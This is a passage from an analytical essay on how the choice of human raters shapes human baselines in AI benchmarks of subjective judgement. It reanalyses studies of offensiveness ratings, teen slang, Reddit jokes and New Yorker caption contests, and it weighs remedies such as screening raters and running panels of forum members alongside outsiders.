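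This is hard to rule out because the analysis accounted for differences between comments but not between individual raters. The 262 raters were split into ten age groups, averaging about 26 people each. If raters' general strictness has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 0.17 points. The published standard error for the 60–64 group is only 0.05 because the analysis treats 50 ratings from one person much like one rating each from 50 people.

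Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the ratings in *Who and What?*, adjusting for each rater's general strictness. After this adjustment, no demographic characteristic still had a clear effect of its own. Their method is designed to pull small and uncertain effects towards zero, so a modest age difference may still exist that 262 people are too few to reveal.

One age pattern remained. Hateful words in a comment influenced older raters' answers more than younger raters'. This could matter more for a baseline than a uniform shift, because it can change which of two comments a rater finds worse. For example, an older rater might find a joke containing a slur worse than a politely worded insult, while a younger rater might find the insult worse.

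In another dataset, on hate speech, Maurer and colleagues found that the effect of age depended on ideology. Older people gave lower ratings than younger people among the most conservative raters, but higher ratings among the most liberal. Matching a sample to the census by age alone would not correct for this. If a platform's older participants were unusually liberal, giving them more weight could make the result less representative.

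### Generations, images and chatbots

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found almost no difference between generations of raters. For their DIVE dataset, they recruited raters on Prolific in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The 637 people in the main analysis each saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, and rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it.

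The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group gave a higher score than one from the second. A value of 50% means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–27 and aged 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |

The age difference is statistically significant because the dataset has almost 32,000 responses, but it is far too small to matter in practice. The oldest group starts at 44, though, so it combines people in their late forties with people over 60, whose ratings stood out in POPQUORN. Quotas with such broad age bands can hide a difference among the oldest raters.

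The gaps between groups are also smaller in the second column. Asking how others would react is close to a prediction question, and people from different groups seem to agree more about other people's reactions than about their own. A baseline with a prediction question may therefore depend less on who the raters are. But Rastogi and colleagues asked about harm, and guesses about what others find funny might not show the same pattern.

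In HUMAINE, chatbots' rankings varied most with raters' age. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each talked to two unnamed chatbots at once about a topic of their choice and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers then ranked 28 chatbots. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

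These are differences in preference, so there is no correct label to compare the votes against. They show that the age mix of a voting panel could change the labels of a benchmark built from its votes. They are weaker evidence that taste differs by age, because participants chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about coding, the two groups were judging different conversations. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots also had nearly the same score, so a small change in score could move one by several places.

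All three researchers work for Prolific, which benefits if customers believe they need carefully selected samples. But Prolific's *HUMAINE* acknowledges that the differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. *HumT DumT* (2025) used a different set of preferences to study one trait, how human-like a chatbot's tone is, and found no significant differences in preference by age, race or gender.

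Older raters could also lower a human baseline if they declare more ties. In HUMAINE, participants aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, and those over 55 in 12.5%. Suppose that a joke baseline allows "equally funny" but counts it as wrong, and that both groups match 65% of the labels when they pick a joke. With HUMAINE's tie rates, older raters would score 56.9% and younger raters 58.7%.

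### Teenage slang

The clearest evidence that age can change a human score comes from a study of slang. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions that children and young teenagers use in games, on social media and in videos. For example, "let him cook" can encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who is about to lose. The study tested 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional content moderators and four language models.

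The adults understood much less than the young users. 404 Media's *AI models and parents don't understand let him cook* gives their scores:

| Task | Parents | Moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the basic meaning | 68% | 72% |
| Interpret the expression in context | 42% | 45% |
| Recognise a harmful use | 35% | 38% |

The models, which are now old, scored about the same as the parents, so they would have looked human-level with parents as the human baseline but poor with 12-year-olds.

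The groups were small, so the moderators' lead of three or four points over the parents could easily be chance. The young participants also had an advantage, because the researchers relied on discussions with people of the same age to establish how the expressions are used. That is reasonable for slang, since its users decide what it means, but it means that young users were both the reference population and one of the groups tested.

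These differences mostly concern knowledge, unlike a preference for one joke over another. A parent who learns what "let him cook" means can answer correctly the next time, so explaining the slang could remove much of the disagreement. Age may also be a proxy for time spent on the platforms where the slang is common.

Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample, so researchers who want to compare a model with young teenagers have to recruit some, with their parents' consent.

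Younger raters don't always score higher. Pei and Jurgens also gave 459 people questions about short passages and scored their answers with F1, shown here on a 100-point scale. People aged 50 to 54 scored 11.6 points higher than those aged 18 to 25, while people over 65 scored about the same as the youngest group. Replacing half of a pool of 18- to 25-year-olds with people in their early fifties would raise the human score by almost six points. These questions have checkable answers, so the result is weak evidence about taste. The analysis also has the same weakness as the analysis of offensiveness ratings.

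### Race, gender and identity

Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men's and women's offensiveness ratings. Black raters rated offensiveness about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, but this difference was also no longer clear in the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues.

POPQUORN's comments came from Ruddit, a dataset with its own offensiveness scores. White raters' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens conclude that Ruddit may largely reflect White people's views. If so, a human baseline with mostly White raters would score higher on Ruddit than one with mostly Black or Asian raters.

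But the gap may only reflect the number of raters in each group. Each comment had 8.7 ratings on average. In a sample that matches the US population, about six of them would come from White raters and about one from a Black rater. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it will correlate more strongly with any other measure of the same thing. Treating the raters' alpha of 0.29 as a correlation gives a rough estimate of this effect. A group that agreed with Ruddit as much as White raters did, but supplied only one rating per comment, would have a correlation of about 0.42, which is close to the figure for Black and Asian raters. A fairer comparison would use one randomly chosen White rater per comment.

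Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, avoided this problem by using panels of equal size. They had three separate pools of Americans rate 25,500 news comments: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identify as neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment. A third of the comments were about African Americans, a third were about LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

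The pools' average ratings were very similar. The odds that a control rater called a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was even smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between those two pools was larger for threats, where the control raters' odds of reporting one were 0.71 times the African American raters' odds, but few comments contained threats.

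Pools with similar average ratings can still differ in ways that affect accuracy. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of a specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The specialised pool's rating was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so the differences largely cancelled out in the overall average, but they would not cancel out in an accuracy score. If the African American pool supplied the labels, a control rater could lose a point for missing an insult and another for objecting to a harmless remark.

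Some of the 12% is due to chance, because any two panels of five people will sometimes disagree. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two panels from the same pool will differ by at least one point on about 11% of comments. Researchers could estimate how much identity adds to this by comparing two panels of African American raters in the same way. There is some evidence that identity has an effect, since 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the two identities, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages were equal. But raters within each pool may also disagree more about comments that mention identity, which would make large differences more likely by chance.

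Recruitment may have made the pools more alike than the groups they represent. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions about toxicity correctly, and the company that hired them chose the highest scorers. It also recruited only people aged 18 to 35, so the study can't show whether an older panel would have reacted differently.

In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one ethnic group and five from all the others, and checked which images only one of the two panels would call unsafe. Of the 450 images that involved bias, a South Asian, Latino or Black panel would probably have called 24 to 28 (about 6%) unsafe that the other raters would have called safe. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary collection, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters were divided.

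### The Cards Against Humanity players

None of these studies measured whether groups differ in what they find funny. Fettach and colleagues came closer by comparing how often language models matched the card choices of players grouped by self-reported gender, sexual orientation, race, political ideology, country and, for Americans, state. They found no evidence of substantial differences, but note that the study had too little statistical power to detect fine-grained ones.

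Only 2,437 of the 4,947 rounds had a known player. These rounds came from 824 players, or about three rounds each. If two groups each had 100 players and 300 rounds, and a model matched 18% of the choices in both, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about ±6 points. The study would probably miss a real difference between a 15% match rate in one group and 20% in the other.

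The comparison is also indirect, because a model could match 18% of men's choices and 18% of women's even if men and women preferred quite different cards, as long as it shared a few favourites with each. A better test would take the rule that always picks the most popular card and check whether it predicts women's choices better when popularity is measured among other women than among men. If it did, this would show that men's and women's tastes differ. The survey didn't ask about age, so the data can't show whether younger and older players find different cards funny.

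### How little demographics reveal about one person

Even where groups differ on average, their members can disagree with one another just as much as with outsiders. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tried to predict individual raters' toxicity ratings and found that information about demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions.

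*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test with 147,648 ratings by 2,614 Americans, covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text. One version received only the text, another also received the person's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text with an identification number for the person instead of the demographics.

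When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, demographic details improved its predictions a little, and the raters' identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. When the model had to predict the ratings of new people, the details made almost no difference. They had mainly helped with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, because the model used that combination to recognise individuals rather than learning how a group tends to answer.

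*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) found, by contrast, that raters' demographics helped a model predict how much people would disagree about a text. The two results don't directly conflict, because this model predicted the disagreement within a panel, not one person's answer. It may also have benefited from recognising particular raters by their unusual combinations of characteristics.

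Demographics also account for little of the variation in other analyses. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Hu and Collier in which raters' characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variance in several datasets. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which examined labels of whether tweets were sexist, 92% of the variance came from differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Even so, raters from Africa were much less likely than the comparison group to call a tweet sexist. In DIVE, members of the youngest generation agreed with one another only about 1.04 times as much as with other people. For young Black raters the figure was about 1.4, so a broad age group can contain a more cohesive subgroup.

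### Why a small effect can still change the verdict

The age mix of a baseline matters even when age explains little of the variance in individual answers. In the first example, if each age group makes up half of the pool, the average is 68%, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.218. Each group is six points from the average, so age contributes 0.06², or 0.0036, which is less than 2% of the variance.

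Age is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a particular rater will match a particular label. Even a gap of 29 points between two groups of equal size, with the same overall average, would explain less than 10% of the variance. But individual differences largely average out over hundreds of raters, while a difference in the age mix does not. The age gap here explains less than 2% of the variance, yet it moves the human score by six points between the two pools, enough to reverse the conclusion about the model.

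It is unknown whether real age gaps on jokes or stories are as large as in the example, but researchers can easily measure the gap in their own baseline by asking raters' ages. Pei and Jurgens asked about demographics at the end of the task, when the questions could no longer influence the ratings, and more than 95% of the people who rated offensiveness answered. With the example's 160 raters under 35 and 40 over 55, an observed gap of 12 points would have a margin of error of about ±6 points, which is precise enough to show that a gap exists but not to measure it closely.

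A paper can then report each group's score and size, and the age mix at which people and the model would score the same (58% under 35 in the example). As with exclusion rules, researchers should choose the groups before seeing the answers. If they test 20 characteristics that make no difference, on average one will still appear significant at the usual 5% level.

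## When raters do not share the audience's interests or platform

Two people of the same age and background can score very differently on joke pairs from r/Jokes if only one of them reads the forum, because the regular reader knows its running jokes and probably enjoys its style. Studies of Reddit jokes and *New Yorker* captions give some idea of how much this matters.

### Reddit jokes and the general public

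In *Humor Detection*, Weller and Seppi tested whether a model could tell popular jokes from unpopular ones. They collected jokes from r/Jokes in March and April 2019 and updated the upvotes every hour. They counted jokes with over 200 upvotes as funny, including the muffler joke, which had 276. This gave them 2,025 funny jokes and 13,884 others. They saw a natural break in the scores at 200, but a joke with 190 upvotes is hardly less popular than one with 210.

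They trained BERT on three quarters of the jokes. From the remaining quarter, they discarded enough unpopular jokes to leave equal numbers of popular and unpopular ones, so guessing would score 50%. For the human baseline, 199 Mechanical Turk workers each answered "do you find this joke humorous?" for about 30 jokes, and they used the most common answer for each joke. The workers and the model also judged some setups without their punchlines and some punchlines without their setups.

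| What they saw | Workers' majority | Trained model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup only | 49.3% | 66.1% | 16.8 points |
| Punchline only | 59.2% | 69.2% | 10.0 points |
| Whole joke | 66.3% | 72.4% | 6.1 points |

In their abstract, Weller and Seppi call the model's results comparable to human performance, and Zhou and colleagues later cite the study as an example of near-human performance. Weller and Seppi are more cautious in their discussion, where they describe a stark difference between the preferences of the general population and those of Reddit users, and suggest that the model learned the kind of humour that r/Jokes users enjoy.

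### Two descriptions of 66.3%

The paper's results table lists the workers' score of 66.3% as accuracy, but the text describes it as the share of jokes that people found humorous. These are different quantities. Half the jokes in the set are popular, so workers who liked every popular joke and about a third of the unpopular ones would have found about 66% of the jokes humorous, with an accuracy of 84%. If they had liked every unpopular joke and about a third of the popular ones, their accuracy would have been 16%.

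Both descriptions would be true if the workers saw only popular jokes. Weller and Seppi hint at this when they introduce the experiment by remarking that Reddit users obviously found "these jokes" humorous. But then the comparison with the model would be unfair, because a worker could have scored 100% by always answering yes, while a model that did so on the balanced set would have scored 50%. The workers' 49.3% on setups suggests instead that they saw a balanced set, since people who couldn't tell popular jokes from unpopular ones would score about 50% on it.

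The workers also gave only about 6,000 ratings. If those covered all three versions of the roughly 1,000 jokes left after balancing, each version had about two ratings, too few for a meaningful majority vote. If the final test used about 500 jokes, the model's lead on whole jokes would have a margin of error of about ±6 points, as large as the lead.

### Why the workers may have scored lower

Even if 66.3% is an accuracy, several things could explain why it is below the model's score. Weller and Seppi emphasise taste, since a worker can understand a joke and still not like it. Workers may also have lacked background knowledge, as some jokes may depend on earlier posts or on news that forum members had followed.

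The question also affects the workers' scores, because it asked for their own taste. Its yes-or-no format makes the score depend on how easily a worker is amused. Suppose a worker would rank 100 jokes in exactly the same order as the forum but finds 80 of them humorous. If 50 are popular, the worker will be right about those 50 and the 20 rejected jokes, and will score 70% despite sharing the forum's taste. The model had learned from balanced training data to expect as many funny jokes as unfunny ones, but the question did not give the workers this information.

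Finally, the model had trained on labels for about 12,000 jokes from the same forum. Its scores on setups suggest that this helped a great deal. With only the setup, it did almost as well as the workers did with the whole joke. Its lead over the workers was also largest on setups, which contain the least humor. Without the punchline, the model must have relied on other features that correlate with upvotes on r/Jokes, perhaps the subject or the length.

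The study can't show how much each cause contributed, because no forum members rated the jokes and no workers predicted the votes.

### How *New Yorker* readers vote

The caption contest is a better comparison because several groups of people have judged similar captions. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes 365 contests, which average 6,044 captions and about 780,000 ratings each. An algorithm shows voters the most promising captions more often, so the top 5% receive 821 ratings on average and the bottom half about 85, which makes the ranking most precise near the top.

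Many voters find even the most popular captions unfunny. The top ten captions average 1.82 on a scale where 1 is "unfunny", 2 is "somewhat funny" and 3 is "funny". At least 18% of their ratings must therefore be "unfunny", and the share is higher if anyone gave a 3.

A rough calculation suggests how well the voters themselves would do as baseline raters. Suppose that 45% of voters call a top caption unfunny, 28% somewhat funny and 27% funny, which gives the average of 1.82, and that the shares for a caption ranked about 1,000th are 77%, 18% and 5%. If a voter's ratings of the two captions are unrelated, the voter will prefer the top caption 47% of the time, prefer the other 12% and rate them equally 41%. If ties are split evenly, a typical voter would match the crowd's ranking on about 68% of pairs. A group of outsiders who scored 61% might therefore be only seven points below the contest's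 own audience.

### One contest, several human scores

Zhang and colleagues paid Prolific workers $12 an hour to select "the caption that is the funniest for the cartoon" from each pair. As in Zhou and colleagues' study, one caption was from the top ten and the other ranked around 1,000th. The models saw five solved examples first, but the workers' instructions contained none.

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, tested 21 non-experts and one expert on similar pairs and on harder pairs, in which one caption ranked in the thirties and the other just after 300th. Zhou and colleagues gave both kinds of pair to five experts, including cartoonists, editors and hosts of podcasts about the contest.

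*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) used two of its own authors and one person familiar with the project as its human baseline. Each attempted 100 pairs of captions. In some pairs, the correct answer was a caption that the crowd had rated highly, and in others it was a finalist that *The New Yorker*'s editors had chosen.

| Raters | Pairs | Human score | Model score |
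|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers (Zhang and colleagues) | 200, top ten against 1,000th | 61% | GPT-4 Turbo: 61% from the image, 67% from a description |
| 21 non-experts (Vural and colleagues) | Top ten against 1,000th (models judged 350) | 55% | o3: 69% |
| Five experts, average (Zhou and colleagues) | 50, 1st against 1,000th | 78% | GPT-4o: 71%, or 85% after training on the crowd's rankings |
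| Five experts, majority vote | The same 50 | 84% | The same |
| 21 non-experts | 30th against 300th (models judged 350) | 52% | o3: 55% |
| Five experts, average | 50, 30th against 300th | 62% | GPT-4o: 56%, or 63% after training |
| Three insiders (Hessel and colleagues) | Crowd's picks, part of 100 each | 84% | GPT-4: 73% |
| Three insiders | Editors' picks, the rest of the 100 | 65% | GPT-3 with extra training: 70% |

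The models in the table are old, but the table also shows how widely human scores range, from 55% to 84% on pairs with one caption from the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. GPT-4o without extra training scores well above the lowest human score and well below the highest. The cartoons and some of the conditions differed between studies, so the choice of raters does not explain the whole range.

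The results on caption pairs are too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models judge captions better than crowdworkers. Models and workers did equally well when both saw the cartoon itself. GPT-4 Turbo's best result, with a written description, was about five points above the workers' score on descriptions, but chance could easily produce that gap with 200 pairs.

The three insiders in Hessel and colleagues' study beat GPT-4 at identifying the crowd's favourites but lost to GPT-3 at identifying the editors'. On the editors' choices they scored 64.5%, the same as a small model that never saw the cartoon or a description of it. Hessel and colleagues therefore warn that human performance is not an upper limit on these tasks, since tastes vary and no single person produced the labels. The crowd's pairs may also have been easier, so the 19-point difference between the insiders'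 two scores may not come only from differences between readers' and editors' tastes.

The choice of raters also affects verdicts on jokes that models write. Zhang and colleagues had people compare captions by Claude 3 Opus with the contest's top ten. Six Prolific workers preferred Claude's captions 34% of the time. Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, preferred them 1.6% of the time, explaining that the human captions were more concise and better phrased.

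### Do experts predict the crowd better?

On the whole, experts pick the crowd's favourite more often than lay raters do, at least when the crowd has a clear one. On the easier pairs, Zhou and colleagues' experts averaged 78%, compared with 61% and 55% for the two groups of lay raters. (These published figures replace the 90% mentioned in an earlier version of the paper.) On the harder pairs, the experts led Vural and colleagues' non-experts by about ten points. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Mankoff chose between the top ten captions as a group and ten captions ranked around 1,000th. He was right 94% of the time, apparently on about 70 comparisons, while Prolific workers scored under 60% and GPT-4 Turbo up to 77.5%.

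Vural and colleagues report the opposite pattern for their one expert, who scored 100% on pairs from Hessel and colleagues' benchmark but 60% on the easier crowd-ranked pairs and 40% on the harder ones. They suggest that experts value originality and craft while the crowd likes accessible jokes. That may be true of some experts, but this result is weaker evidence than judgements from five experts on 50 pairs each, because the round percentages suggest a very small sample. If the expert judged ten pairs of each kind, a score of 60% would be compatible with a true accuracy from 26% to 88%.

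The reason the experts did better is less clear. Both they and the crowdworkers were asked to pick the funniest caption, but people who edit or discuss the contest for a living also know what its voters like. Zhou and colleagues found that any two experts chose the same caption in 77% of the easier pairs, so they agreed with the crowd about as often as with one another. If professional comedians who never read the magazine scored close to 61%, the experts' advantage would probably be familiarity with the audience rather than skill at judging jokes.

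The model that Zhou and colleagues trained had plenty of that familiarity, having learned from 5,580 pairs ranked by the same crowd. A person spending 30 seconds on each pair would need more than 46 hours to go through them all. After training, the model scored about seven points higher than the average expert and matched the experts' majority vote. Telling a model who the audience was did not have the same effect. GPT-4o scored 71.3% when told to judge as the magazine's audience would and 73.5% without that instruction, although the second figure comes from a smaller set of pairs.

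### When raters don't get the reference

Taste can't explain every gap between groups of raters. In another of Hessel and colleagues' tasks, people saw a cartoon with five captions, four of them from other contests, and had to find the one written for it. Although this task has a correct answer, the three insiders scored 94% and Vural and colleagues' non-experts only 53%. The non-experts may have missed cultural references, found the English difficult or made less effort. In Vural and colleagues' tests, o3 scored 83%, which would seem superhuman if the non-experts were the only baseline, but is well below the insiders' score.

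Internet memes can require even narrower knowledge. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MemeBench*, asked models to explain 1,253 Chinese and English memes, about half of them from the world of anime, comics and games. One shows an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette. The official is Zhuge Liang, a figure from Chinese history and fiction, and the joke is that his grief for his rival Zhou Yu is a performance. Someone who doesn't know the story can describe everything in the picture without understanding the joke.

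Bilingual annotators who knew this culture wrote the reference explanations. When two other people explained 150 of the memes without seeing the references, 98% of the references were at least partly compatible with their explanations. Partial compatibility is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that people with the right background largely agree about what a meme means, even if they disagree about how funny it is.

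Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 26 models, with complete explanations for 60.3% of the memes. It covered the visible content of 92.3% but gave the necessary background for only 69.7%. General crowdworkers could easily show the same pattern, and a low human baseline would then mostly reflect how few of them follow anime and games.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models web search guided by a database of characters and other cultural references. Gemini's score rose to 63.9%. The search fixed about a quarter of its failed explanations but made 11.5% of the successful ones fail. Raters could get similar help, such as a short note on who Zhuge Liang was.

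### Do Reddit's preferences carry over?

Fein and colleagues tested whether a model trained on LitBench's forum votes could predict what crowdworkers like. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained model picked the best and worst of each set. 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices agreed with the crowdworkers' no better than chance.

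Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that preferences learned from Reddit apply to new stories, but the result is only weak evidence for that. The two stories in each pair were the extremes of 64, so the task should have been easy for a judge with widely shared taste. There were also only forty pairs. If people's agreement with the model varied between pairs as much as in the earlier examples with jokes, the margin of error would be about ±8 points, and the result would not quite rule out an even split.

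The same model matched 78% of LitBench's own labels. The fall to 57% may partly reflect differences in the labels and the stories, as well as any difference between Reddit's taste and the general public's. LitBench's labels combine many votes, while the 57% counts individual choices. If every pair had split 58 to 42 in favour of the model's choice, a majority of 11 independent raters would have agreed with the model on about 71% of pairs. The stories also changed from human-written to machine-written.

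To find out how far the forum's taste is shared, researchers would have to show crowdworkers LitBench's own pairs.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for use of the forum | Differences in taste and knowledge | Few people qualify, and some will claim to |
| Recruit in the community | The same, more directly | Moderators may refuse, and members may remember the items |
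| Ask for a prediction | Raters lose points for reporting their own taste | Outsiders may have to guess |
| Show solved examples first | The model has seen labels and the raters haven't | The score no longer reflects untrained people |
| Use two groups of raters | Uncertainty about what a low score means | Roughly twice the price |

Researchers can screen people without revealing the qualifying answer by asking which of ten websites or forums, including r/Jokes, they visited in the past month. If 10% of a platform's participants read r/Jokes, finding 200 readers means screening about 2,000 people. At one minute each and $12 an hour, the screening costs $400, twice as much as the 2,000 joke-pair judgements in the earlier example.

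When few people read a forum, even a low rate of false claims can let in a large share of non-readers. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people read r/Jokes and tick a box saying so, and that 5% of the other 900 tick it too. Then 45 of the 145 people who qualify, or 31%, are not readers. A question about the forum's customs or running jokes would remove many of them. This is safer than a practice test with labelled joke pairs, because it selects for familiarity with the forum rather than directly for agreement with its votes.

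Recruiting on the forum avoids most false claims, but it needs the moderators' permission, and a post that looks like an advertisement may not stay up long. Volunteers are probably the most active members rather than typical voters. Some will also have seen the jokes before and remember how popular they were. Using recent posts reduces this problem, and researchers can ask raters to mark any joke they recognise.

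Asking raters to predict the audience's judgement is the easiest remedy because it only changes the wording of the question. But it may do little for raters who have never visited the forum, much as GPT-4o did no better when its prompt specified whose taste to follow.

Solved examples help raters judge for an audience they don't belong to. Showing Zhang and colleagues' workers five or ten labelled pairs would have taken a few minutes per person and put them in the same position as the models. The examples should come from items outside the test. A model trained on thousands of pairs from the audience would still have an advantage, which the paper should mention.

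### Two groups, one set of jokes

A low human score can mean that the raters don't share the audience's taste or that the items are difficult for everyone. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing people from inside and outside the audience. For example, they could take two benchmarks made from different forums and ask members and non-members of each forum which joke in each pair they find funnier.

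| | General crowdworkers | Forum members | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 60% | 61% | 70% |
| Benchmark B | 60% | 74% | 70% |

With crowdworkers alone, the two benchmarks look identical, and the model is ten points ahead on both. On benchmark A, members match the votes hardly more often than outsiders do, so there is little sign of a mismatch between the raters and the audience. The pairs may instead be close, the votes noisy or the members' tastes divided. On benchmark B, members score 14 points higher than outsiders and also outscore the model, so it would be misleading to write that "the model beats humans" without saying which humans.

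With 100 people in each group and ten pairs per person, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about ±5 points. That is precise enough to detect the 14-point gap on benchmark B but not to rule out a small mismatch on benchmark A. The groups should judge the same pairs and have similar ages, or an age difference could be mistaken for an effect of the forum. Equal scores don't prove that the groups have the same taste, because each may match the votes on different jokes. Researchers can check this by comparing the groups' choices pair by pair.

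The 14-point gap could still reflect differences in either knowledge or taste. Researchers could test this by giving half of the crowdworkers a note on any unfamiliar reference before each pair. If the note raised their score from 60% to 65%, missing knowledge would account for about five of the points. The note should explain the reference but not the joke, because explaining a joke can make it less funny.

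A final question could also ask the crowdworkers to predict the forum's votes. If they scored 60% when choosing by their own taste but 70% when predicting the votes, they understood the forum's preferences fairly well without sharing them.

### When the general public is the right comparison

Forum members are arguably the wrong baseline for a claim about ordinary people. If a company says that its model predicts Reddit's favourite jokes better than the average person does, it should test average people. If a magazine would otherwise pay crowdworkers to choose its captions, the model only has to beat those crowdworkers. In both cases, the baseline should reflect the raters' unfamiliarity with the audience.

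If the 66.3% is an accuracy on the same kind of test, Weller and Seppi's result shows only that a model trained on r/Jokes matched the forum's votes more often than crowdworkers' own reactions did. It doesn't show that the model identifies funny jokes better than ordinary people do, or even that it better predicts what ordinary people find funny. Testing the second claim would require the general public to supply both the reference labels and the human score. On that test, a model that predicted Reddit's votes perfectly might do worse than the crowdworkers it had beaten.

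The recruitment studies showed that crowdworkers are also an imperfect sample of the public. A paper that uses them can describe them as "US workers on Prolific who do not read r/Jokes" rather than "humans", so that readers know whom the model was compared with.
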